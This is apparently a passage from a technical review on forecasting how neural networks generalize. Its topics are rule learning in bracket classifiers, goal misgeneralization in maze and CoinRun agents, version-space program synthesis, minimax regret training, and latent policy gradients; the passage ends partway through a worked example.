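Each classifier gives its answer at a marker placed after the last bracket. Li and colleagues measured how much attention each head pays from this marker to every bracket, and looked for heads that track violations. A violation is a position by which more brackets have closed than opened. The string `())(((` contains one:

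| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened minus closed so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Violation? | no | no | yes | no | no | no |

Strings with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets could appear in training, so researchers can find heads that respond to violations without using any unfamiliar strings.

An attention head tracks violations on a string if its attention weights on the violations are all higher, or all lower, than its weights on all the other brackets. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80 per cent of the familiar strings that contained both violations and other brackets. Violations matter to the nesting rule but not to the counting rule, so the researchers expected models with a hierarchical head to follow the nesting rule.

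The expectation was mostly right. Of the two- and three-layer models with such a head, 96 per cent gave the nesting answer on more than half of the unfamiliar strings. But about a third of the models that did so had no such head. The C-RASP program for balanced brackets makes this less surprising, because it needs only plain averages and no special attention to violations.

"More than half" is also a loose standard. Only 28 of the 270 models gave the nesting answer on at least 90 per cent of the unfamiliar strings, and three gave it on all of them. A hierarchical head therefore indicates which answer a model tends to give, but not how it will answer each string.

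The second task was forming questions, as in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, where models could learn to move either the first auxiliary or the main verb's. Li and colleagues studied 79 six-layer language models and looked in the first three layers for a head that puts more than a fifth of its attention on the main verb's auxiliary in at least 80 per cent of familiar sentences. Their figures imply the following results on unfamiliar sentences:

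| | Mostly moved the main verb's auxiliary | Mostly moved the first auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| Models with such a head | 45 | 14 |
| Models without one | 8 | 12 |

A forecast based on the head would have been right for 57 of the 79 models (72 per cent). Always predicting the main verb's auxiliary would have been right for 53 (67 per cent), so using the head improved the forecast only slightly.

### What the internals add to the training settings

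Li and colleagues also tested forecasts on bracket models they had not used to fit the forecasting method. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Forecast based on | Left-out models chosen at random | All models with one combination of depth and weight decay left out |
|---|---|---|
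| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When other models with the same settings are available, the settings alone give the best forecast. The 0.85 for hierarchical heads also includes some easy cases, because one-layer models never learned the nesting rule and never had hierarchical heads.

In the last column, the settings were bound to score close to 0.5 because the models in each left-out group had the same depth and weight decay. They differed only in seed and in width, which had no clear effect on the rule they learned. The internals could still partly tell these models apart, which no forecast made before training can do. But a score of 0.73 means that the method ranks a pair of models wrongly about a quarter of the time.

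### Predicting a rule without causing it

An attention head that is associated with the nesting rule does not necessarily help the model apply it. To check, Li and colleagues replaced every head's attention pattern with a plain average and retested the bracket models.

Most hierarchical heads were of two types. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations, while sign-matching heads do so only if the string ends in a violation and otherwise attend more to the other positions. Models with violation-detecting heads followed the nesting rule less after the change, as expected if the heads helped them follow it. Models with sign-matching heads followed it more, so those heads seem to have reduced rule-following even though their presence predicted it.

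This result depends on grouping the heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings, which a forecaster would not have seen. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on unfamiliar ones. When Li and colleagues grouped heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, disabling either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. The question task is a clearer example of prediction without causation, because disabling the predictive heads there changed the models' behaviour on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average.

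Li and colleagues compare their approach to genetics studies that link red hair with tolerance to painkillers. Such a link can help with prediction even if neither trait causes the other. The sign-matching heads may be a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or they may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

To make this kind of forecast, someone first has to train many models and observe what they do on unfamiliar inputs. The forecast then relies on the new model resembling those earlier ones. If a new training method produced the heads without the rule, the forecast would be wrong, and the model's behaviour on familiar inputs would not reveal the problem.

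Causal tests on familiar inputs are not reliable either. Replacing the attention patterns reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, but often had large effects on unfamiliar ones. The two effects were weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who tested only familiar strings could conclude that a mechanism was unimportant when the model depended on it for unfamiliar ones.

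*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports a similar forecast for language models, which tend to generalize between two ways of writing arithmetic problems if both engage the same internal units. The study describes this result as "statistical prediction" and has no theory of why it works or when it should stop working.

### Checking whether the usual mechanism is at work

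Causal mechanisms were more useful for predicting the behaviour of a single model. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer particular prompts correctly. They started from mechanisms that earlier research had proposed and tested.

One task is to find the name that appears only once in a prompt such as "Anna and Ben were working at the school. Ben decided to give a book to". In the proposed mechanism, the model first computes whether the answer is the first or the second name, then retrieves the name in that position. To find where the model stores the position, the researchers ran it on two prompts and copied part of its internal activity from one run into the other. If the copied part stores "second", the model should output the second name in the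 other prompt, whatever that name is. A search procedure finds the part of the activity for which copying has this effect most reliably.

They then used the stored position to predict errors in two ways:

- **Counterfactual simulation.** The model answers the new prompt, and its answer implies a position. The researchers copy the stored position from this run into several familiar prompts that the model gets right. If the model now outputs the names in the implied position, they predict that its original answer was correct.
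- **Value probing.** A simple classifier learns from familiar prompts to read the stored position. If it is unsure about the position in a new prompt, the researchers predict an error.

The main baseline was the model's confidence, measured by the probability it assigned to its own answer. The table shows one change for each of the five tasks. The scores are again AUROC, here for ranking correct answers above wrong ones, and the confidence column gives the best score from four versions of the confidence measure.

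| Task | Change to the prompt | Confidence | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the name that appears once | Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Say whether a price lies within a range | different currency symbol | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Name the country a city is in | both worked examples from one country | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | misleading fifth option | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
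| Obey an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter | reworded request | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Across ten such changes, counterfactual simulation did best on eight and improved the average score by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods, which included confidence scores and classifiers trained on other internal activity. Value probing averaged 0.75, only slightly better than a standard confidence score at 0.72. The gain was small for exam questions, where the known mechanism covers only the choice between lettered options, not the law or algebra needed to choose correctly.

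Huang, Tao and colleagues found that many parts of the network predicted whether its answers to familiar prompts were correct. Few still did after the prompts changed, and those few tended to be parts the model used to produce its answer. The apparent conflict with the bracket results may arise because Li and colleagues compared many models, and training may leave the same side effects in all the models that learn a rule. Within one model, activity that plays no part in the answer can change with the wording while the answer stays the same.

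Neither method strictly predicts behaviour in advance, because both need the model to process the new prompt, and counterfactual simulation also needs the model's answer. They could warn a user not to trust an answer, but they don't identify which untried prompts will cause trouble.

They also don't predict what a wrong answer will be. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang (2026) studied circuits, small parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on a task when the rest is disabled. Many closely matched the full model's correct answers but failed to reproduce most of its errors. On the task with names, one circuit reproduced only 14.2 per cent of the errors. Restoring some attention heads that the circuit had left out raised this to 75.1 per cent and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. A circuit that explains a model's correct answers can therefore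 leave out the parts responsible for its errors.

### The maze network and the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for goals inside a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

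Mini and colleagues recorded its choices in 5,239 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. It reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so always predicting "cheese" would have been right that often. A formula using three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time. The network was less likely to reach the cheese if

- the cheese was far from the top-right corner in a straight line;
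- the path from the fork to the cheese was long;
- the cheese was far from the fork in a straight line.

The distance from the corner mattered most. Removing it reduced accuracy to 75.9 per cent, while removing either of the other distances reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. The straight-line distance from the fork should be irrelevant to an efficient maze solver, because the walls determine how far it has to travel. The effect of this distance suggests that the network tends to move towards cheese that is close in a straight line.

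Mini and colleagues derived this formula from the network's behaviour in mazes with the cheese outside its usual region, not from the network's internals. It can predict the network's choice in another maze of that kind, but only because they had already watched the network in thousands of them. Parts of it may apply more widely. In 13 networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes, a longer path from the fork to the cheese and a greater distance between the cheese and the corner always made the network less likely to choose the cheese. The effect of the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese was less consistent.

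Mini and colleagues then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, the activity marked the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced the activity in those 11 with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When the replacement activity came from a maze with the cheese in the same place, the preferred move changed in 11 per cent. The channels therefore affect the network's choices mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

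Raising a single number in one channel often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze, although this worked less well for places far from the route to the corner. Moving the real cheese steered the network more effectively than editing all 11 channels, so the network must also track the cheese in ways that Mini and colleagues hadn't found. Some edits had unexpected results. Adding a signal for the top-right corner drew the network towards that corner, but subtracting the same signal didn't make the network go there less.

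The internals added evidence that the network represents the cheese and uses its position, which behaviour alone could only suggest. They also gave the researchers some control over where the network went. But Mini and colleagues didn't use the channels to predict which goal the network would pursue in a given maze, and the 82.4 per cent figure came entirely from measuring the maze.

### Missing rules and changing mechanisms

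Forecasts from internals usually depend on a list of possible rules. Li and colleagues knew to look for violations because they already had the nesting rule in mind. They found the first-bracket rule only when they ran the models on unfamiliar strings and 18 one-layer models followed it. None of these 18 had a hierarchical head, so a forecaster who knew only the nesting and counting rules would have predicted counting and been wrong on about 55 per cent of the strings. The maze network also sometimes goes to neither the cheese nor the corner, so a list of only those two destinations would be incomplete.

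A mechanism can also behave differently outside the inputs on which researchers studied it. Earlier work had labelled one attention head in a small language model a "previous-token head", which attends to the word or word fragment just before the current one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that, on a more varied set of 150 passages, this head attended most to the previous token only 42 per cent of the time.

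Training data can fail to determine what a network's internals represent, just as they can fail to determine which rule it learned. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a translation model trained on data in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to these people could represent "doctor" or "male", and the training data cannot show which. The two interpretations lead to different predictions for a sentence about a female doctor, so a researcher would have to test the neuron on sentences about female doctors or men who are not doctors.

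### Standards of evidence in 2026

Lee and colleagues argue that claims about a network's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rate four families of methods and find that none clearly meets all three standards. These ratings are judgements, and some seem too harsh. Lee and colleagues rate attention as failing all three, but attention patterns helped Li and colleagues predict which rule their models would follow. They also rate concept bottlenecks as failing the prediction standard, but reading the SCoBots tree revealed how the Pong agent would fail.

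*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tests predictions from internals on harder problems. It uses mathematical olympiad problems and language models that do well on them. Each entry receives a problem that a model has solved and a type of change, such as new side lengths for a triangle, and must predict whether the model will still be right on most of the altered versions. Entrants may use the model's weights, internal activity and output probabilities. The organizers keep the test problems private.

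This setup is close to the forecast a user would want before relying on a model, although the organizers define the types of change in advance. In preliminary tests on one model with eight billion parameters, a classifier that read the model's internal activity was right 58 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. With a reported margin of 7.5 percentage points, that result is hard to distinguish from guessing. A classifier based on the model's uncertainty while it worked through the problem reached 69 per cent, with a margin of about 10 points. This better classifier did not require an explanation of how the model solves the problem. The organizers scheduled a workshop on the competition for mid-December 2026.

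## Can we list the goals that fit the training data and find where they disagree?

Researchers have mostly worked out by hand which rules a network might have learned. Program synthesis, the field that builds programs automatically from examples or descriptions, is more systematic. Its methods can cover every candidate rule or goal in a chosen language and find inputs on which the candidates disagree.

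### From examples to surviving programs

In *Programming by demonstration using version space algebra*, Lau, Wolfman and colleagues (2001) built a text editor that learns repetitive edits from the first one or two that a user makes. It keeps a version space, which is the set of all programs in a given language that fit every example so far. Suppose the user moves the cursor from the start of line 5 to the start of line 6. "Move to the next line" and "go to line 6" both stay in the version space, while "go to line 7" is removed.

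A very small language might have only three kinds of command: move down some number of lines, go to a line with a given number, and go to the last line. If the demonstration uses a file with six lines, one command of each kind fits the demonstration. The table shows which line each of these commands would move the cursor to in the demonstration and in two new situations.

| Surviving command | From line 5 of 6 (demonstration) | From line 2 of 6 | From line 2 of 10 |
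|---|---|---|---|
| Move down one line | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Go to line 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Go to the last line | 6 | 6 | 10 |

A distinguishing input is one on which two programs give different outputs. Line 2 of the six-line file distinguishes the first command from the other two, and line 2 of the ten-line file distinguishes all three. If the user shows where the cursor should go in the ten-line file, only one command is left.

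Component-based synthesis assembles programs from given parts, and lecture slides from Purdue University list distinguishing inputs as one of its ingredients. An "oracle" supplies the correct output for any input the software submits. The oracle can be a person who knows what the program should do or, when the aim is to understand existing code, the code itself. *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010) used this approach to write new programs and to make sense of deliberately obscured ones.

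Jha and Seshia (2015) point out in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* that this kind of questioning is certain to end with finitely many candidates but may not with infinitely many. Choosing the best question is hard in general, so Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Information-theoretic User Interaction*, pick the input whose answer is most uncertain. If the three commands above are equally likely, this rule favours the ten-line file over the six-line file, because its answer gives 1.58 bits of information rather than 0.92.

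A question can also cover a whole class of inputs. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user, Alice, who blurs every face in a photo except her own. She might want to blur everyone else, everyone who isn't smiling, or everyone who isn't blonde. The paper's tool describes an imaginary photo on which the programs for these goals disagree, and asks who should stay unblurred. It found the intended program in every test task, whereas earlier methods failed on up to 36 per cent of them.

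### Goals in a corridor

In a toy example, an agent in a corridor of five to nine cells gets a point for touching a coin. In training, the agent always starts in cell 1 and the coin always lies in the last cell, at the right-hand end. A lamp stands in a random cell between them. Each level runs for a fixed time, whether or not the agent has touched the coin.

Suppose every goal has the form "go to X and stay there", where X is the coin, the lamp, the left end, the right end, the end farther from the starting point, or a cell numbered from 1 to 9. That makes 14 goals, and training reward excludes 11 of them. An agent that went to the lamp or the left end would never touch the coin. Each numbered cell is the last cell in corridors of at most one length, so the nine numbered-cell goals fail too.

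The three remaining goals earn full reward in every training level. To separate them, we can look for a layout in which they lead to different cells. These are some possibilities in a nine-cell corridor:

| Agent starts in | Coin lies in | "Go to the coin" ends in | "Go to the right end" ends in | "Go to the farther end" ends in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cell 1 | cell 4 | cell 4 | cell 9 | cell 9 |
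| cell 7 | cell 9 | cell 9 | cell 9 | cell 1 |
| cell 7 | cell 4 | cell 4 | cell 9 | cell 1 |

Only the third layout separates all three goals, and researchers would have to record where the agent stops to tell them apart. The score alone would not be enough, because an agent on its way to cell 1 passes the coin in cell 4 and gets the point anyway, much as CoinRun agents pick up coins by accident.

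They could also ask the designer what the agent should do in the layout, and run the trained agent there. The designer's answer identifies the intended goal, and the run identifies the goal the agent has learned, provided that goal is on the list. The run is an observation of only that layout, but it supports advance predictions about all the others. *Interactive Program Synthesis* (2017) describes a simpler type of question, which asks whether a program should use a certain input at all. The paper applies it to spreadsheet-style tasks, but a designer could also be asked whether the starting point should matter.

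When every goal that fits the training data leads to the same behaviour, we can predict that behaviour without testing which goal the agent learned. For example, in a 50-cell corridor with the agent in cell 1 and the coin in cell 50, all three goals lead to cell 50. Lau and colleagues make predictions by running every program that fits the training data on the new input and collecting the outputs. Shah and colleagues suggest that an AI system could keep every function that fits its training data and defer to a person whenever the functions disagree. They warn that a system that requires all the functions to agree may be too cautious, and that averaging over them instead makes its choices depend heavily on the probability assigned to each one beforehand.

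Sometimes there are too many goals to list. In another example from Shah and colleagues, an assistant learns to book flights from two of Alice's past choices. Both times she took the only non-stop flight, which was at night. The assistant scores flights by adding up weights for cost, stops and night travel. Alice's real weights are −1, −5 and −3, but weights of 1, −5 and 2 explain her choices equally well and favour expensive night flights. A choice between two non-stop flights could distinguish the two sets of weights, for example a day flight costing 4 units and a night flight costing 8. Alice's weights give the day flight −4 and the night flight −11, so she would take the day flight. An assistant using the other weights would score them 4 and 10 and book the night flight.

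### Which goal is the simplest?

Armstrong and colleagues write that an AI trained on insufficient data selects the simplest goal compatible with them. If so, one could rank the surviving goals by the length of the shortest program for each and predict that the agent will learn the first on the list. But the ranking depends on the language's primitives, the basic words it provides. The table compares two possible languages for the corridor:

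| Goal | Language of moves | Language of objects |
|---|---|---|
| Go right | `repeat: right` (2 words) | `goto last cellsRightOf agent` (4 words) |
| Go to the coin | `repeat: if coinRight: right else: if coinLeft: left` (8 words) | `goto coin` (2 words) |

Someone using the first language would predict that the agent will run past a coin in the middle of the corridor, while someone using the second would predict that it will stop at the coin. The predictions differ even though both languages can express both goals and the training data are the same.

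For general-purpose programming languages, this effect is limited. Switching languages can lengthen the shortest version of a program by at most the length of a translator between the two languages. But a translator is far longer than any of the programs in the table, so this limit doesn't help rank them.

A ranking by length is therefore useful only if the language's primitives resemble whatever makes a rule easy for the network to learn. An experiment in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, suggests that the format of a network's inputs can affect which goal it learns. A mouse in a maze earned reward for reaching some cheese, which nearly always lay on a dish in training. The network received the maze as a stack of grids, with one grid marking the cheese and one or more marking the dish. With a single dish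 grid, a network trained in the ordinary way was fairly unlikely to learn "go to the dish", even when few training levels placed the cheese away from the dish. Adding copies of the dish grid made the network much more likely to learn that goal, although the copies contained no new information.

Lau and colleagues let the designer assign odds to programs instead of ranking them by length. For example, someone editing a web page is less likely to mean "move 634 characters forward" than "move to the next table". The designer can judge this from knowing what people do with text editors. Assigning odds to goals in the same way would require knowing what training tends to produce.

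### Letting a person choose between two rewards

Armstrong and colleagues applied the idea of multiple goals to CoinRun in 2023. Their agent, ACE, first trained on ordinary levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without any reward, and saved images from the first 50 time steps of each. By comparing these with the training images, the algorithm produced two reward functions that fitted the training data, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

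A person could then look at one high-scoring image for each function and say which function was right. The images serve as a distinguishing input, and the answer is one bit of information. After another 100,000 time steps of training on the chosen function, ACE got the coin in 71.70 per cent of 50,000 new levels. A version that received no answer and maximized the average of the two functions got it in 65.42 per cent, compared with about 59 per cent for the standard agent.

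Unlike the standard agent, ACE also turned back for a coin it had passed. But the algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't tell how it arrived at the right two candidates or whether it would do so with a longer list of possible goals. It also needed images from the new levels, where the coin had already been moved, so the method is more useful for correcting an agent in an unfamiliar environment than for predicting the problem beforehand.

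### When training tolerates the wrong goal

Training can settle on a goal that earns slightly less than the maximum reward, whereas a version space excludes a program after a single mistake. Shah and colleagues demonstrated this in a 14-by-14 gridworld with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gained one point for each apple and lost one point each time it collided with a monster while carrying no shield. If it had a shield, the monster and the shield both disappeared. Shields earned no points, so the best policy was to collect them while monsters remained and then concentrate on apples.

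The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200 steps. Monsters were almost always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent that always preferred shields to apples did well in short episodes. After step 25, trained agents had often destroyed every monster. The agents trained on 25 steps went on collecting shields and ended up with more shields and fewer apples than those trained on 200 steps. The agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

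Episode length was therefore enough to change the goal, even though the rules and rewards were the same. The short episodes also contained evidence against the wrong goal, since the agents ate some apples and never earned a point for picking up a shield. But the agents lost too little reward by ignoring this evidence for training to correct the goal. The goal they learned was somewhere between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields only when there are monsters", so a list with only those two entries would have missed it.

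Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a theorem about this kind of tolerance. They call a level distinguishing if an agent could pursue the proxy goal perfectly and still fall more than C short of the best possible return on the intended goal. A return is the total reward, with later rewards counting slightly less, and ranges from 0 to 1. They assume that a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the levels in later use are distinguishing, and that training stops at a policy whose average return is within ε of the maximum.

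If α is no greater than ε, training may stop at a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere:

- On the other training levels, pursuing the proxy is also the best way to pursue the intended goal, so nothing is lost.
- On the distinguishing levels, the policy can lose at most 1 each. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is within the tolerance.
- In later use, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels, or more than β × C on average.

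Suppose that 1 per cent of training levels are distinguishing, training stops within 2 per cent of the maximum, and C is 0.9. The policy then loses at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.9 if every later level is distinguishing. The theorem establishes that this outcome is possible, but not how likely training is to reach such a policy instead of one that pursues the intended goal.

### Searching for the level with the most regret

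The alternative that Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied is to judge a policy by its worst level instead of its average. Their measure is regret:

regret(policy, level) = best possible return on the level − the policy's return on it

Minimax regret training looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret. It can be seen as a game in which an adversary picks levels to maximize the agent's regret and the agent learns to reduce it. If the agent ignores the cheese and runs to a corner, the adversary moves the cheese away from that corner. The adversary is in effect searching for inputs that tell goals apart, but it doesn't need a list of goals.

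This provably works because a policy that can see the whole level can in principle act optimally in each one, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has regret of at most ε on every level. Its average return is therefore within ε of the maximum for any mixture of levels, however rare the distinguishing levels were in training. Anyone who knew that training had reached such a policy could predict near-optimal behaviour on every level without working out which proxies were possible.

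It matters that the adversary maximizes regret rather than just minimizing the agent's return. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues had the adversary minimize return in the maze with the corner, usually about 80 per cent of the levels it stored were impossible to solve, and the agents did badly even on ordinary levels. An impossible level has no regret, because no policy could do better.

They tested minimax regret training in three kinds of maze, each with a different proxy, and varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. For comparison, they trained agents on levels drawn at random in the same proportions. The last column shows roughly how large the share had to be before this ordinary training produced the intended behaviour.

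| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed with random levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | reach the cheese | reach the top-left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | open chests | collect keys | 10% |

In the first maze, all the regret-based methods succeeded with a share of 1 per cent, and some succeeded with less. In the dish maze, even training on random levels for 1.5 billion steps didn't match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

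The most successful adversary made new levels by editing stored ones and used each level's exact regret. It produced the intended behaviour in all three mazes at every share above zero. But calculating exact regret requires the best possible return. An algorithm could compute that return in these small mazes, though for keys and chests it had to check 21,600 collection orders per level. In complex environments the calculation is intractable, as *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes, so practical methods use estimates.

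One common type of estimate subtracts the agent's current return from the highest return it has ever achieved on the level. This estimate can miss the levels where the agent has the most to learn. If the best possible return is 1 and the agent has never scored, the true regret is 1 but the estimate is 0, so the adversary passes over the level. Something like this seems to have happened with keys and chests, where training with the editing adversary and estimated regret did worse than training on random levels.

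The adversary must also be able to reach the distinguishing levels. When the training source contained none, the adversary failed unless its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese. The guarantee also applies only if the training game reaches a near-optimal solution. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) states a related guarantee, which holds only once the agent and adversary reach an equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing only its own strategy. The theorem therefore can't yet support a forecast for an agent trained with current methods, although the experiments give good reason to expect fewer wrong goals.

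Finding the most informative levels may not always be necessary. When Shah and colleagues placed the CoinRun coin at random within the last 20 per cent of each training level, their agent learned to get coins anywhere. But in the cheese maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the cheese within a region near the corner in the distinguishing levels. Training on random levels failed for every region size they tried, while regret-based training sometimes succeeded.

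### Goals that are not on the list

The main objection to listing goals is that the chosen language may not be able to express the agent's actual goal. The corridor language includes "go to the right end" but not "keep moving right". These two goals lead to the same cell in every corridor with a solid end wall. When Langosco and colleagues let CoinRun agents pass through the end wall, the agents kept going. A forecaster using the corridor language would have had no reason to build a level like that, since none of the 14 goals involves anything beyond the wall.

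Barnaby and colleagues also assume that the intended program is among their candidates. If the conditions available to their tool can't distinguish two programs, it derives new conditions from those programs, which improves the questions but doesn't add any candidates. Similarly, the flight assistant could never learn to choose the flights with the least daytime travel, because no setting of its three weights expresses that goal.

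The problem is worse for trained agents than for program synthesis. A user who wants a program knows roughly what it should do and can reject every option if none is right. We can predict an agent's behaviour from a list of goals only if the list includes the goal the network has learned, which may be one that no person would think of.

A richer language makes an omission less likely, but it also includes more goals that fit the training data, and these will agree on fewer new layouts. With no restriction on the language, every possible behaviour on a new layout is predicted by some goal that fits. A richer language also wouldn't have helped with the bracket classifiers' first-bracket rule, because a version space would exclude that rule for its errors on the training data.

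Minimax regret training doesn't require a list of goals, but someone still has to choose the space of levels. If no level in that space has an end wall that the agent can pass through, the adversary can't test the agent on such a level, and the theorem doesn't cover how the agent would behave there.

Running the agent on a layout where the listed goals lead to different cells can at least sometimes show that the list is incomplete. If the agent starts in cell 7 with the coin in cell 4 and settles in cell 6, all three surviving goals are wrong. If it settles in cell 9, its goal may be to go to the right end, but it may instead be to keep moving right for ever, since a solid wall would stop it there.

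## Can an agent's training history predict which goal it will pursue?

Several goals usually fit an agent's training data. Ranking them by simplicity helps predict which one the agent will pursue only if the ranking reflects how easily networks learn each goal. To estimate this, Brown and Young trained many agents on different goals, recorded what each one pursued in unfamiliar mazes, and fitted a small mathematical model that predicts an agent's preferences from a description of its training.

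### Coloured shapes in mazes

Each maze was an 8-by-8 grid in which every cell had a 20 per cent chance of being a wall. The agent started in a random free cell and earned reward for reaching an object in another free cell. The object was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, plus, diamond or ring. The agent saw only the pixels and chose its moves using a convolutional network with 4.8 million parameters, a type of network designed for images.

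A training pipeline is the sequence of goals an agent learns. Some pipelines had one stage, such as red crosses only. Others had two, such as blue diamonds and then red crosses, and the second stage started from the weights produced by the first. In some pipelines, the mazes also contained a distractor, a second object that earned no reward. The 190 pipelines produced 298 agents.

In the tests, Brown and Young put two objects in each maze and counted how often the agent reached one, the other or neither. They added a new colour (green) and two new shapes (a circle and a hollow diamond), which made 24 possible objects and 276 pairs. An agent trained only on red crosses has never had to choose between a blue cross and a red ring. It could have earned full reward in training by going to crosses, to red things or to any object.

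### What the agents came to prefer

Forecasting a preference makes sense only if the agent has a stable one. Brown and Young checked this with Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. Each object gets a score V, and the probability that the agent picks A over B is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one. "Neither" also counts as a competitor, with its score fixed at zero, so the agent tends to ignore objects with negative scores. When each agent's scores were fitted on three-quarters of the pairs, they picked the preferred object in 89.73 per cent of the rest, excluding near-ties. This figure measures how coherent the agents' choices were, not how well anyone could forecast them from training, because the scores came from the same agent's choices between other pairs.

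Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, but this depended on the shape. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black, also the colour of the walls, had the least influence, and agents trained on black objects chose by shape.

Agents kept preferences from earlier goals. An agent that learned to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. This makes sense because the second stage had no blue diamonds, and the old preference carried no penalty. To check that the pattern was general, Brown and Young compared training pipelines that differed only in one feature of the first goal. Agents valued a feature much more if it had appeared in their first goal, even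 when it was absent from the second.

When the two goals shared a feature, the first stage also affected what the agent learned in the second. Agents trained first on another red object and then on red crosses came to value red even more, but valued crosses much less than agents trained on red crosses from the start. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change the result considerably, though Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common. Training reward often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but in some pipelines it didn't drop at all, because the agent was already willing to go to objects that shared a feature with its old goal.

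Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Leon Kamin's 1969 experiment, in which rats first learned that a noise predicted a shock. When a light then accompanied the noise, the rats learned little about the light, because the shock no longer surprised them. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this into an equation in which learning is proportional to the error in the animal's prediction. Brown and Young's forecasting method closely resembles this equation.

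### Latent policy gradients

The method, called latent policy gradients, replaces the network's millions of parameters with ten latent weights, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training would change them. An object is described by a list φ of ten numbers, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the others. Its value to the agent is

v = φ · (S w)

where w is the list of latent weights and S is the saliency matrix, a 10-by-10 table of numbers that is the same for every agent. The diagonal entries of S control how quickly each feature gains value. The other entries allow for feature confusion, in which training on one feature changes the value of another. Because values add up over features, a red cross is worth the value of red plus the value of cross.

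The effect of a training stage follows in four steps:

1. In a maze with one object, the agent reaches it with probability p = e^v / (1 + e^v) and otherwise does nothing.
2. Simulated training increases p + τ · h(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). This second term is largest when p is one half, so it stops p from rising all the way to 1. The constant τ sets its strength.
3. The slope of this objective with respect to p is 1 + τ · log((1 − p)/p). Since (1 − p)/p equals e^(−v), the slope is 1 − τv, which reaches zero when v = 1/τ.
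4. The value can also be written as v = d · w, where d = Sᵀφ and Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns swapped. The quickest way to change v is to move w in the direction of d, so every update goes that way.

Training therefore moves w along d until the goal's value is 1/τ:

new w = old w + d × (1/τ − old v) / (d · d)

The settings of w that give the goal a value of 1/τ form a plane perpendicular to d. The first stage projects w onto that plane, meaning it moves w to the nearest point on it. A second stage projects the result onto a second plane. The actual calculation takes 100 small steps per stage, so it only approximates a full projection, and a distractor adds another term to each step.

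### Red crosses, then blue crosses

An invented example shows how this produces both persistence and blocking. The features are red and cross, S is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 2, 1/τ is 4, and all latent weights start at zero. For a red cross, φ is (1, 1), so d is (1, 2) and d · d is 5. The new weights are 4/5 × (1, 2), or 0.8 and 1.6. Multiplying them by S again gives red a value of 0.8 and cross a value of 3.2.

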